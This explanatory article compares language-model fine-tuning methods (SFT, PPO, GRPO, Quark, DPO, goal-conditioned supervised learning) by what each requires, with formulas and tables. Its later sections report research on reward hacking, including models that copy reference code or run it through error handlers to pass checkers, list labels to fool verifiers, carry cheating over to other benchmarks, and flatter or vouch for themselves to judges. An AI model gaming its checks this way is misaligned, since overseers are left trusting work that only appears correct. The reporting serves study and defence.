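# Comparing LLM fine-tuning methods by what they require: reward models, value models, paired data and scored data

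## What parts can a fine-tuning method need?

Fine-tuning is further training of a language model to change how it responds. It follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large body of it. A model that has only been pretrained continues whatever text it receives. The RLHF Book, an online textbook on these methods, illustrates this with the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has only been pretrained, supplies George W. Bush's name and then continues with news fragments and a note about the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has been fine-tuned, answers in two sentences.

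The textbook divides fine-tuning into three kinds, which developers usually run as stages of one process. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate good responses. Preference fine-tuning uses judgements about which responses people prefer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses a program to check the model's answers, mostly in mathematics and code.

Fine-tuning methods, even those of the same kind, differ in what they need before training can start. A method may need a second model that scores answers, a third that predicts those scores, pairs of better and worse answers, or a decision about which examples count as good. *Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method whose main attraction is how little of this it needs. The first version of the paper, from May 2026, compares the method with its rivals in a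 yes/no table. Reading that table requires some vocabulary and notation.

### A language model as a policy

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the tokens written so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A program picks one, appends it, and runs the model again until the response ends.

In reinforcement learning, or machine learning from rewards, a policy is a rule that gives each available action a probability. Lambert's *Lecture 3*, from a course on post-training, maps reinforcement learning terms onto language models. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the reward is a score that arrives once the response is complete. Treating the whole response as one action is equally valid. The choice matters because a method that works token by token can in principle assign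 credit to one part of a response and blame to another.

Write $x$ for the prompt, $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ for a response of $T$ tokens, and $\theta$ for the model's parameters. The policy $\pi_\theta$ gives token $y_t$ the probability $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it. The probability of the whole response is the product of these, and its logarithm is therefore a sum:

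$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Suppose the prompt is "The sky is", and the model gives "blue" a probability of 0.5 and then the full stop 0.8. The response "blue." has probability 0.4, and its log-probability is −0.693 − 0.223, or about −0.92. Log-probabilities are never positive, and closer to zero means more likely. Nearly every method below uses the log-probability of a response, partly because the product of the token probabilities becomes very small over several hundred tokens, and partly because a sum gives each token its own term that training can raise or lower.

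### Learning from examples

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) pushes up the log-probability of responses in a dataset. The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is the log-probability with its sign reversed:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

For "blue." above, the loss is 0.92, and it would fall to zero if the model gave both tokens a probability of 1. Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer* documentation, which describes a widely used software library, gives this formula and calls it token-level cross-entropy. When a dataset separates prompts from responses, the library by default computes the loss only on the response tokens, so the model isn't trained to write the prompts.

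The formula has no term for quality. An excellent response and a passable one affect the parameters in the same way if both are in the dataset, so quality has to be judged earlier, when somebody chooses the data. With graded feedback, that usually means keeping only responses that score above a cutoff. For their SFT baselines, Li and colleagues kept the top 25% of responses by score in two tasks, writing non-toxic text and writing efficient code. In a third task, recommending products, they kept everything that users had rated 3 or more out of 5.

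### Learning from scores

The other approach gives the score a place in the objective. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the standard goal as

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The first part is the average score $r(x,y)$ over prompts from a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ and responses that the policy generates. The scorer can be anything that turns a response into a number. It may be a reward model (a learned scorer, usually trained on people's comparisons of responses) or a verifier (a program such as a unit test).

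The second part is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Here the divergence is the average of $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over the policy's responses. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage of training, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. If the reference model gives "blue." a probability of 0.4 and the policy gives it 0.8, the log-ratio is $\log 2$, about 0.69. With $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty lowers that response's score by about 0.07.

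Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only on text resembling its training data, and the penalty keeps the policy close to such text. The penalty also preserves variety, since without it the policy might settle on a single high-scoring answer. Lambert adds reward hacking, the failure practitioners worry about most, in which the policy produces degenerate or repetitive text that the reward model happens to rate highly. A verifier for mathematics leaves less to exploit, so developers who use one often shrink or remove the penalty. Some then drop the reference model too.

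This objective is harder to optimise than the SFT loss. The score belongs to a finished piece of text, and since tokens are discrete choices there is no smooth path from the score back to the parameters. Policy-gradient methods get around this by sampling: the policy writes some responses, and training then changes the parameters in the direction

$$\Psi\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x),$$

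where $\nabla_\theta$ marks the direction in parameter space that makes $y$ more likely and $\Psi$ is a number for how good $y$ was. A positive $\Psi$ makes the response more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. A common choice for $\Psi$ is the advantage, meaning how much better the response turned out than expected. SFT's update has the same form with $\Psi$ fixed at 1, except that the responses come from a dataset and none of them ever gets a negative weight.

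Online and offline training differ in where the responses come from. Online training repeatedly has the policy generate new responses (rollouts), scores them and updates the policy. Offline training uses a fixed dataset. An online method therefore needs a scorer that can rate new responses throughout training, while an offline method can use existing scores. For example, a shop's log of star ratings is enough for offline training but not for online training, because the customers aren't there to rate each new recommendation.

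The term "offline" describes the training and implies little about where the data came from. For their toxicity experiment, Li and colleagues had the base model write a response to each training prompt and scored the responses with Perspective API, an automatic toxicity rater. The training still counts as offline because they did this only once, before it began.

### The methods

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is the classic online method. The policy generates responses, and a scorer scores them. A value model, trained alongside the policy, predicts the final score partway through each response, which gives every token its own advantage. Lambert counts four models in memory in the usual set-up: the policy, the value model, the reference model and the reward model.

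Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024 in its work on mathematical reasoning, keeps most of PPO but drops the value model. The policy generates several answers to each prompt, and GRPO calculates each answer's advantage by comparing its score with the group's average. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage.

Quark (Quantized Reward Konditioning; Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) is also online but looks much more like SFT. It samples responses, scores them, and sorts the pool into equal-sized groups from worst to best, each with its own special token. Training puts that token in front of the prompt and applies the ordinary imitation loss plus a KL penalty. At test time, the user supplies the token for the best group.

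Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is an offline method derived from the score objective above. It trains on a fixed dataset of response pairs, each with one response marked as better, and raises the log-probability of the better response relative to the worse one, measuring both against the reference model. The policy generates no responses during training.

Goal-conditioned supervised learning (GCSL) applies Quark's central idea to a fixed dataset. In Li and colleagues' setup of the classic form, the trainer sorts scored responses into bins once (five by default) and adds each response's bin token to its input. The model learns to produce the kind of response each token stands for, and the user then requests the top bin.

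The paper's own variant, GCSL-bey, changes the goal from "score in this range" to "score at least this much". A response that meets four thresholds becomes an example for four goals, though GCSL-bey uses only thresholds above the median score of the training set. A further version, GCSL-bey-NL, replaces the special tokens with plain instructions such as "Generate a response with a non-toxicity score greater than 0.80."

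### What the data look like

Hugging Face's *Dataset formats and types* uses "The sky is" as its running example. Suppose a scorer rates three responses to that prompt, giving "blue." 0.9, "up." 0.5 and "green." 0.1. The methods would use these data in four different forms.

| Form of data | What one record holds | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | "The sky is" → "blue." | SFT |
| Preference pair | "The sky is"; better: "blue."; worse: "green." | DPO |
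| Scored response | "The sky is" → "up.", score 0.5 | Classic GCSL, GCSL-bey |
| Prompt plus scorer | "The sky is", and a scorer to mark whatever the policy writes | PPO, GRPO, Quark |

SFT would keep "blue." and, depending on the cutoff, perhaps "up." as well. Classic GCSL keeps all three and labels each with its bin. With thresholds at 0, 0.4 and 0.8, GCSL-bey turns the same three responses into six records before any filtering: "blue." serves as an example for all three goals, "up." for two of them, and "green." only for "at least 0". For PPO, GRPO and Quark the three existing responses are optional, since the policy will write its own. (Quark can start its pool from existing responses if there are any.)

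Some of these forms convert into others. Hugging Face's guide shows how to turn a preference pair into a demonstration by discarding the worse response, and how to split a pair into two separate responses labelled good and bad. It gives no way to turn a demonstration into a pair, because a lone demonstration has no second response to compare it with. Scored responses are the most flexible of the fixed forms. Three scored answers to one prompt yield three pairs, or one or two demonstrations, but a log with only one scored answer per prompt yields no pairs. The guide lists six types of dataset, none of which is a response with a graded score. The closest is a response with a true-or-false label.

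### The six-column comparison

In the May 2026 version of the paper, the table was in an appendix and had seven rows and six columns: offline training, no reward model, no value model, no pairwise data, no binary data splitting, and no bounded learning constraint. The entries below come from the paper's running text and from descriptions of the methods by Lambert, Rafailov and colleagues, and Lu and colleagues, not from the appendix.

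| Method | Offline training | No reward model | No value model | No pairwise data | No binary data splitting | No bounded learning constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GRPO | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Quark | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| DPO | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| SFT | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Classic GCSL | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
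| GCSL-bey | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Most of the grid's headings are negative, so it is easy to misread. "Yes" is always the convenient answer. Under "no reward model", for example, it means that the method doesn't need one. According to the DPO row, DPO trains offline, needs paired data but no reward model, value model or cutoff between good and bad examples, and is not subject to the bounded learning constraint. The GCSL-bey row also covers GCSL-bey-NL, since the wording of the goal changes none of the answers.

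The pairwise column covers only the data used to train the policy, so PPO gets a "Yes" even if someone collected pairs to train its reward model. Binary data splitting means dividing graded scores into two classes, as SFT does by separating the top 25% from the rest.

The last column, the bounded learning constraint, differs from the others because it is a prediction about results, not something anyone supplies. The prediction is that a model trained by imitation will tend towards the average quality of the examples it imitates. Li and colleagues make this criticism of SFT, classic GCSL and Quark. PPO, GRPO and DPO are marked "Yes" only because Li and colleagues do not criticise them for it. GCSL-bey is marked "Yes" because they claim that threshold goals mitigate the problem.

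A later version of the paper omits the table and softens this last idea, calling it "an imitation tendency" instead of a "constraint". It adds that the mathematics behind the idea "does not establish an upper bound on performance for unseen prompts."

The six columns also leave out the reference model, a frozen copy of the original model. DPO's loss contains one, Quark's KL penalty needs one, and PPO and GRPO normally use one. Plain SFT doesn't need one. GCSL-bey's basic loss doesn't either, but for the toxicity task Li and colleagues followed Quark and added a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.05. A method can therefore have "Yes" in every column and still use a reference model in practice.

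## Which methods need a reward model?

According to the six-column table, only PPO, GRPO and Quark need a reward model. This is accurate only if "reward model" covers any source of scores. These three methods need a scorer throughout training, but for many tasks the scorer can be a verifier. None of the seven methods requires a reward model in the usual sense, a model trained to predict which responses people prefer.

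### Learning scores from comparisons

A reward model is normally a language model with a different last layer. It outputs a single number for the whole response instead of a probability for each next token. According to the RLHF Book, developers usually start from the SFT model and train it on preference pairs.

Pairs contain no scores, so training needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The standard rule is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcomes of paired comparisons. Let $r(x,y)$ be the reward model's score, $y_w$ the response that the annotator preferred and $y_l$ the other one. The predicted probability of the annotator's choice is

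$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

and the loss is $-\log P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)$. Suppose the reward model gives the preferred response 1.2 and the other 0.2. The gap is 1, the predicted probability is 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. Had the annotator preferred the response with 0.2, the probability would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31, and training would push the two scores much harder in the opposite direction.

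The loss used to train a reward model on paired responses depends only on the gap between their two scores, so adding 100 to both scores wouldn't change it. Since both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, the loss also doesn't make scores comparable across prompts. This is harmless for GRPO, which compares responses to the same prompt, but it could matter for Quark and GCSL, which sort responses to different prompts into common bins.

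The comparisons don't have to come from people. For its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, the company DeepSeek used an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, to judge pairs of responses for helpfulness. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair four times with the order shuffled, and that the developers kept only pairs with a clear difference in score. They also balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected responses so that the reward model wouldn't learn to favour long answers, which left 66,000 pairs. Reward models don't always need pairs, however. For safety, the developers trained a separate reward model on single responses labelled "safe" or "unsafe", covering 106,000 prompts.

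### Who or what supplies the scores?

The table's single column combines three requirements: whether a method needs scores, whether it needs them for responses generated during training, and whether the scorer must be a learned model.

Li and colleagues assume that the scores for GCSL are already in the data, "either from direct user feedback or from pre-existing task evaluators." The recommendation task used customers' ratings, and the code task used scores from running each program and comparing its speed with reference solutions. But the toxicity scores came from Perspective API, which is itself a learned classifier. In that case, GCSL's "Yes" means that nobody had to train a new scorer or keep one running, although the method still relied on a learned one. Perspective API also measured the final results, so a consistent mistake in its scores could shape the training data and go unnoticed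 in the evaluation.

The other half of the column doesn't fully hold for the code task. Li and colleagues also compared their method with PPO and Quark on this task, and both online methods got their rewards by executing each new program in a sandbox, not from a reward model in the ordinary sense.

| Method | What it needs | When | Must a learned model supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, GRPO, Quark | A score for each new response | Throughout training | No |
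| Classic GCSL, GCSL-bey | A score for each response in the dataset | Before training | No |
| SFT on the best-scoring responses | Scores, to apply the cutoff | Before training | No |
| SFT on expert demonstrations | No scores | – | – |
| DPO | A judgement of which response is better | Before training | No |

PPO can even manage with demonstrations alone. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarding PPO*, first fine-tuned a base model on demonstrations in the ordinary way. They then used the two versions as a scorer, with the reward

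$$\tilde r(x,y) = \log \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x).$$

A response scores well if SFT made it more likely, so PPO pushes the model further in the same direction. With Mistral-7B, the average over four benchmarks rose from 30.0 after SFT to 32.4. With Llama 3 8B, accuracy on an instruction-following test rose from 28.4% to 41.5%, while PPO with a conventional reward model reached 31.1%. But Llama's score on graduate-level science questions fell from 25.7% to 18.3% when it reasoned step by step. Still, the method shows that PPO doesn't require a separately trained reward model.

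### DeepSeek-R1's rewards

The best-known case of large-scale training without a reward model is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the experimental predecessor of DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek trained it by applying GRPO directly to a pretrained model, without SFT. The reward gave equal weight to accuracy and format. For mathematics, the model had to put its final answer in a box so that a program could compare it with the correct one. For competition programming, a compiler ran the model's code against test cases. The format reward depended on whether the model had put its reasoning between the required tags. Over training, the model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

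*DeepSeek-R1* gives two reasons for avoiding learned reward models. The developers found that these models are prone to reward hacking during long training runs, and retraining them takes a lot of computing and complicates the training process.

DeepSeek used learned reward models to train the final DeepSeek-R1 because the model also had to write well and answer general questions, and no program can check whether an essay is helpful. The second stage of reinforcement learning lasted 1,700 steps, but DeepSeek used the preference rewards only for the last 400 because longer use risked reward hacking. In the paper's graph of a run where this happened, the helpfulness reward keeps rising while the model's performance on Codeforces programming problems falls.

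A single training run can thus use a verifier for some questions and a reward model for others. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a similar division, with rules used wherever they can check the answer and a reward model used for the rest. The reward model checks whether free-form answers match a reference answer, and it also scores creative writing, which has no reference answer.

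When a model improves after training with a verifier, the verifier's verdicts may not be the cause. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward-based training, cites the finding that random and even incorrect rewards can improve some models, such as Qwen2.5-Math. Since random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, some of the improvement in these models must come from abilities they already had.

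### What happens when the scorer is wrong?

Any scorer only approximates what people want, and a policy trained hard enough against it may learn to exploit the difference. Measuring this with human judges would require them to rate a great many responses. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a large "gold" reward model, with 6 billion parameters, in place of the humans. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used these labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained a policy against a proxy using PPO, normally without a KL penalty, and recorded the policy's gold score during training.

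The proxy score kept going up. The gold score went up, reached a peak and came down again. Write $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the original one. The gain in gold score followed the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that depend on the proxy. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at $d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. At about 2.7 times that distance the gain is back to zero, and the policy is no better by the gold standard than before training, though its proxy score is higher than ever.

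Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$ and nearly the same $\alpha$, so the policy could move further before the gold score peaked. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies barely beat chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examines how far a policy should be allowed to move given the number of comparisons used to train its reward model.

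Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. At any given distance from the original policy, the gold score was no higher with the penalty than without it. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

Two errors probably cause the curve. The simpler one is noise. Suppose a proxy's score is true quality plus independent random error, both normally distributed, with variances of 4 for quality and 1 for error. A response that scores 5 points above average will then be only 4 points better on average, since $4/(4+1)$ of the excess is real. This kind of noise makes quality rise less than the score, but it can't make quality fall as the score rises. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall to responses unlike anything in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the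 reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

Offline methods such as GCSL and filtered SFT are less exposed to the second error, because a policy trained on a fixed dataset can't try new responses on the scorer and learn which tricks it rewards. They are still exposed to the first, because the top-scoring responses in any dataset owe their scores partly to luck. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that DPO's results follow a curve of the same form, even though its reward is only implicit.

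Retraining the reward model on fresh responses should help an online method. According to the formula, covering the same distance in $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds $\beta d \log k$ to the gold score. This assumes that the constants stay the same in every round, which Gao and colleagues did not test. Their gold model is also only a substitute for human judgement, and the curves can't show where the two differ.

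### How accurate are reward models?

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested more than 100 reward models. For most questions, a model had to pick the one good response out of four, so guessing would score 25%. The best model averaged 84.1%. It scored 98.4% on spotting off-topic answers, 77.6% on mathematics and 66.3%, its lowest score, on precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u". A learned scorer makes least sense for instructions like these, and the researchers used small programs to check which responses obeyed them.

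A reward model that scores higher on such a test doesn't reliably produce a better policy. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with the results of best-of-n sampling, in which the reward model picks the best of several finished responses. But when Malik and colleagues ran PPO with 17 reward models, those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of about the same quality. Some of the highest-scoring reward models produced clearly worse policies, apparently because they were built on a different base model from the policy.

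*Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' tastes, found a similarly weak link between how reward models rank on benchmarks and how they rank after PPO. For the three benchmarks it compared, the rank correlations were 0.03, 0.14 and 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement. Anyone choosing a reward model for PPO therefore has to try it in training, which makes a verifier more appealing.

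### Policies can game verifiers too

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* calls rule-based checking "resistant to manipulation or exploitation." That is true for a boxed answer to a mathematics problem but much less so for code, because a program can pass the tests without doing the intended task.

*Kevin* (2025) describes training a model to write fast code for graphics processors. The checker tested whether the new code gave the same results as a reference version written in PyTorch, a standard library. Early on, a small model often copied the reference, or used an error handler to run the reference whenever its own code failed. Such tricks spread quickly when the task is too hard, because if every genuine attempt in a group fails, the copy is the only response with a positive reward and training reinforces it strongly. A more capable starting model helped, but it still optimised the trivial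 operations and left the important ones in PyTorch. The developers then gave zero reward to any response that used PyTorch functions.

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) describes a form of gaming that is harder to spot. The researchers gave models puzzles that call for a general rule, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". Several models instead listed the right label for each train in the example, which passed a verifier that checked only whether the labels were correct. The researchers saw this in models trained with verifiable rewards, including GPT-5 and Olmo 3, and not in GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 or Ministral, which had no such training. This suggests that the training method is the cause, but the comparison doesn't fully isolate its effect because these are finished products that differ in many other ways.

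*Countdown-Code* (2026) tracks cheating through training, using a task where the researchers can tell a true solution from one that only passes the tests. Models that had learned to cheat on this task also cheated on HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems, and less often on harder problems from LeetCode.

Developers can't find these errors by studying the rewards, because a wrong response that the verifier accepts gets the same reward as a right one. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves that even the complete training record gives no advantage in detecting accepted errors. It proposes auditing some of the responses independently and using the results to correct the training. For instructions that a program can check, other researchers have added a reward model or a language model that judges whether the response does what the user intended. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward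 Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) points out that this brings back the extra model that the verifier was meant to replace.

### Judges and rubrics

Essays, medical advice and other open-ended work often have no verifier, so developers increasingly use a language model as the judge. In *GRAM-R²*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) distinguish reward models that output a number from generative ones, which write their verdict as text. A generative model can explain its reasons before it names the better response, and this seems to improve accuracy. On the RM-Bench test, GRAM-R², which writes out its reasons, was 10.1 percentage points more accurate than a number-only reward model built on the same 8-billion-parameter language model, and 6.9 points more accurate than a generative one that didn't use their training method.

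A judge can also work from a rubric, a checklist written for the particular prompt. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, define the reward as

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j},$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the response meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight. They gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and the avoidance of known pitfalls 0.9. With one criterion of each kind, a response that misses only the important one scores 2.2/2.9, or 0.76. A verifier is the special case of a rubric with a single criterion that a program can check.

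In their experiments a language model wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, usually with a reference answer in front of it. GRPO then trained a 7-billion-parameter model, with gpt-4o-mini as the judge. The judge worked better when it read the rubric and gave one overall mark than when a program added up the weights. Gunjal and colleagues compared several sources of reward on 1,000 held-out medical conversations from a benchmark called HealthBench:

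| Training signal | Score |
|---|---|
| SFT on expert answers, no judge | 20.4% |
| Judge gives a mark from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Judge also sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Judge uses a rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Judge uses a rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Judge uses a rubric written by people | 34.8% |

Adding either a checklist or a reference answer to the plain judge raises the score by about 8 points, and adding both raises it by 12. Part of that gain may come from similarities between training and testing, since HealthBench grades with rubrics and, in the main experiments, gpt-4o-mini judged both the training responses and the finished models. On a multiple-choice science test, where scores don't depend on a judge's preferences, the best rubric method improved on plain marking by about 7% in relative terms, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench.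 Rubrics are also useful where verifiers exist. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes work in which combining verifiable and rubric rewards did better than using either alone.

Judges also have weaknesses that policies can learn to exploit. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise. The biases include scoring responses higher for being long, flattering the user, or vouching for themselves. *OPD Before RL* (2026) measures the last bias. Responses that claimed to be correct or to satisfy the rubric scored 0.83 out of 1 on average, but their average fell when another language model regraded them with instructions to look for supporting text. At one point in training, all eight responses got full marks for 41.2% of prompts. GRPO can't learn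 from the rubric on those prompts because no response scores above the average.

Researchers now detect this much as Gao and colleagues did, but with a stronger judge in place of the gold model. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades the policy's responses every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. A judge that is always too generous would only raise its scores by a constant amount, so if the training judge's scores rise while the stronger judge's fall, the policy must be learning to exploit the training judge. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a panel of three leading models and counts a criterion as met only if all three agree. These judges are still imperfect. Each scored between 79 and 81 out of 100 for agreement with human graders in medicine and science, which is roughly how well human graders agree with one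 another.

Two of the proposed defences change the rubric. Rubric Dropout hides a random selection of the criteria at each training step. *RubricArmor* (2026) finds and repairs defects in the criteria before training starts. Both still depend on a language model to grade every new response. So for open-ended tasks, the table's "No" for PPO, GRPO and Quark is usually right in practice, even though the methods themselves don't require a reward model.

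## What does PPO's value model do, and when can it be dropped?

PPO is the only method in the six-column table listed as needing a value model. A value model, also called a critic, predicts partway through a response what score the reward model will give the finished response. The two are easy to confuse because both are usually language models that output a number. PPO uses the value model's predictions to give each token its own advantage. Other estimates can replace these predictions, so the table entry reflects how people normally run PPO. Without a good value model, training generally needs more sampled responses to find a reliable update direction.

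### PPO's clipped objective

PPO makes one or more updates from each batch of scored responses. After the first update, the policy is no longer exactly the model that wrote the responses. PPO keeps track of the difference with a ratio for each token,

$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy as it was when it generated the batch. In the form given by Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, PPO then maximises the average over responses of

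$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \min\Big(\rho_t A_t,\; \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\Big).$$

Here $A_t$ is the token's advantage, and the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$ with the nearer end of the range.

If $\epsilon = 0.2$ and a token had probability 0.5 when the policy wrote it, a positive advantage means that raising the probability increases the objective until it reaches 0.6, where the ratio is 1.2. Above 0.6 the objective is flat, so this batch can't push the token any further. If the advantage is negative, the objective is flat below 0.4. Taking the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms matters when an update has moved a token the wrong way. If a token with a positive advantage has dropped to 0.3, the unclipped term is smaller and still has a slope, so training pushes the probability back up.

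Clipping limits how far the policy moves from the version that generated the current batch, while the KL penalty limits how far it moves from the reference model over the whole of training.

The value model affects this objective only through the advantage $A_t$, so any other method that produces an advantage for each token can replace it.

### Turning predictions into advantages

$V_t$ is the value model's prediction just before token $t$, and $R$ is the final score. In the simplest version, training minimizes the squared error $(V_t - R)^2$ at every token.

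Suppose a response has three tokens and a final score of 1. The value model predicts 0.4 from the prompt alone, 0.6 after the first token and 0.9 after the second. One way to assign credit is by how much each token changed the prediction:

$$\delta_t = V_{t+1} - V_t, \qquad \delta_T = R - V_T.$$

This gives 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1. Another way is to compare the actual score with the prediction before each token, $R - V_t$, which gives 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE), the standard method in PPO, covers both of these and everything in between:

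$$A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\, \delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2 \delta_{t+2} + \cdots$$

The setting $\lambda$ runs from 0 to 1. (The general formula also discounts later rewards, but language-model training usually leaves this out.)

| Token | Prediction before it | Advantage, λ = 0 | Advantage, λ = 0.5 | Advantage, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.375 | 0.6 |
| Second | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.4 |
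| Third | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

With $\lambda = 0$, the first two advantages come entirely from the value model, and the real score affects only the last token's advantage. With $\lambda = 1$, every token's advantage includes the full real score.

The choice of $\lambda$ matters because the value model's predictions can be wrong. Suppose it predicts a 90% chance of success after the second token, but the policy would actually succeed only half the time. The correct advantage for that token is 0.5 − 0.6, or −0.1, so training should make it less likely. With $\lambda = 0$, the estimated advantage is +0.3 every time, so training makes the token more likely. Generating more responses doesn't help, because the same error affects every estimate. With $\lambda = 1$, the estimate is +0.4 when the response succeeds and −0.6 when it fails, which averages out to the correct −0.1. But no single estimate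 is close to −0.1, so it takes many responses to find the right direction. Lowering $\lambda$ generally reduces this scatter, called variance, but increases the persistent error, called bias.

With $\lambda = 1$, even bad predictions don't bias the update. $V_t$ depends only on the text before the token, so it shifts the advantage of every possible next token by the same amount. Such a shift has no effect on average, because the probabilities of the possible tokens $a$ always sum to 1:

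$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a) = \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

A number subtracted from the score in this way is called a baseline, and a good one reduces the variance. If the policy answers a question correctly 90% of the time, training without a baseline reinforces whichever correct answers the policy happens to write and ignores the failures. With a baseline of 0.9, a correct answer gets +0.1 and a failure gets −0.9.

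Long responses make $\lambda$ hard to set. A common value is 0.95. *VAPO* (2025), from ByteDance's Seed team, points out that $0.95^{100}$ is about 0.006, so the real score contributes almost nothing to the training signal for a token 100 places before the end. In a chain of reasoning several thousand tokens long, nearly all tokens would depend on the value model's predictions alone. *VAPO* instead sets $\lambda = 1 - 1/(\alpha l)$, where $l$ is the response length in tokens and $\alpha$ is a constant, so $\lambda$ gets closer to 1 as responses get longer.

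### GRPO's group average

GRPO gets its baseline by generating several responses to the same prompt. For a group of $G$ responses with scores $R_1, \dots, R_G$, the advantage of response $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}.$$

Suppose four responses score 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the correct response gets +1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58. GRPO puts these numbers into PPO's clipped objective, giving every token in a response the same advantage:

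$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|} \min\Big(\rho_{i,t} A_i,\; \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_i\Big),$$

where $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in response $i$. The original version also subtracts a KL penalty.

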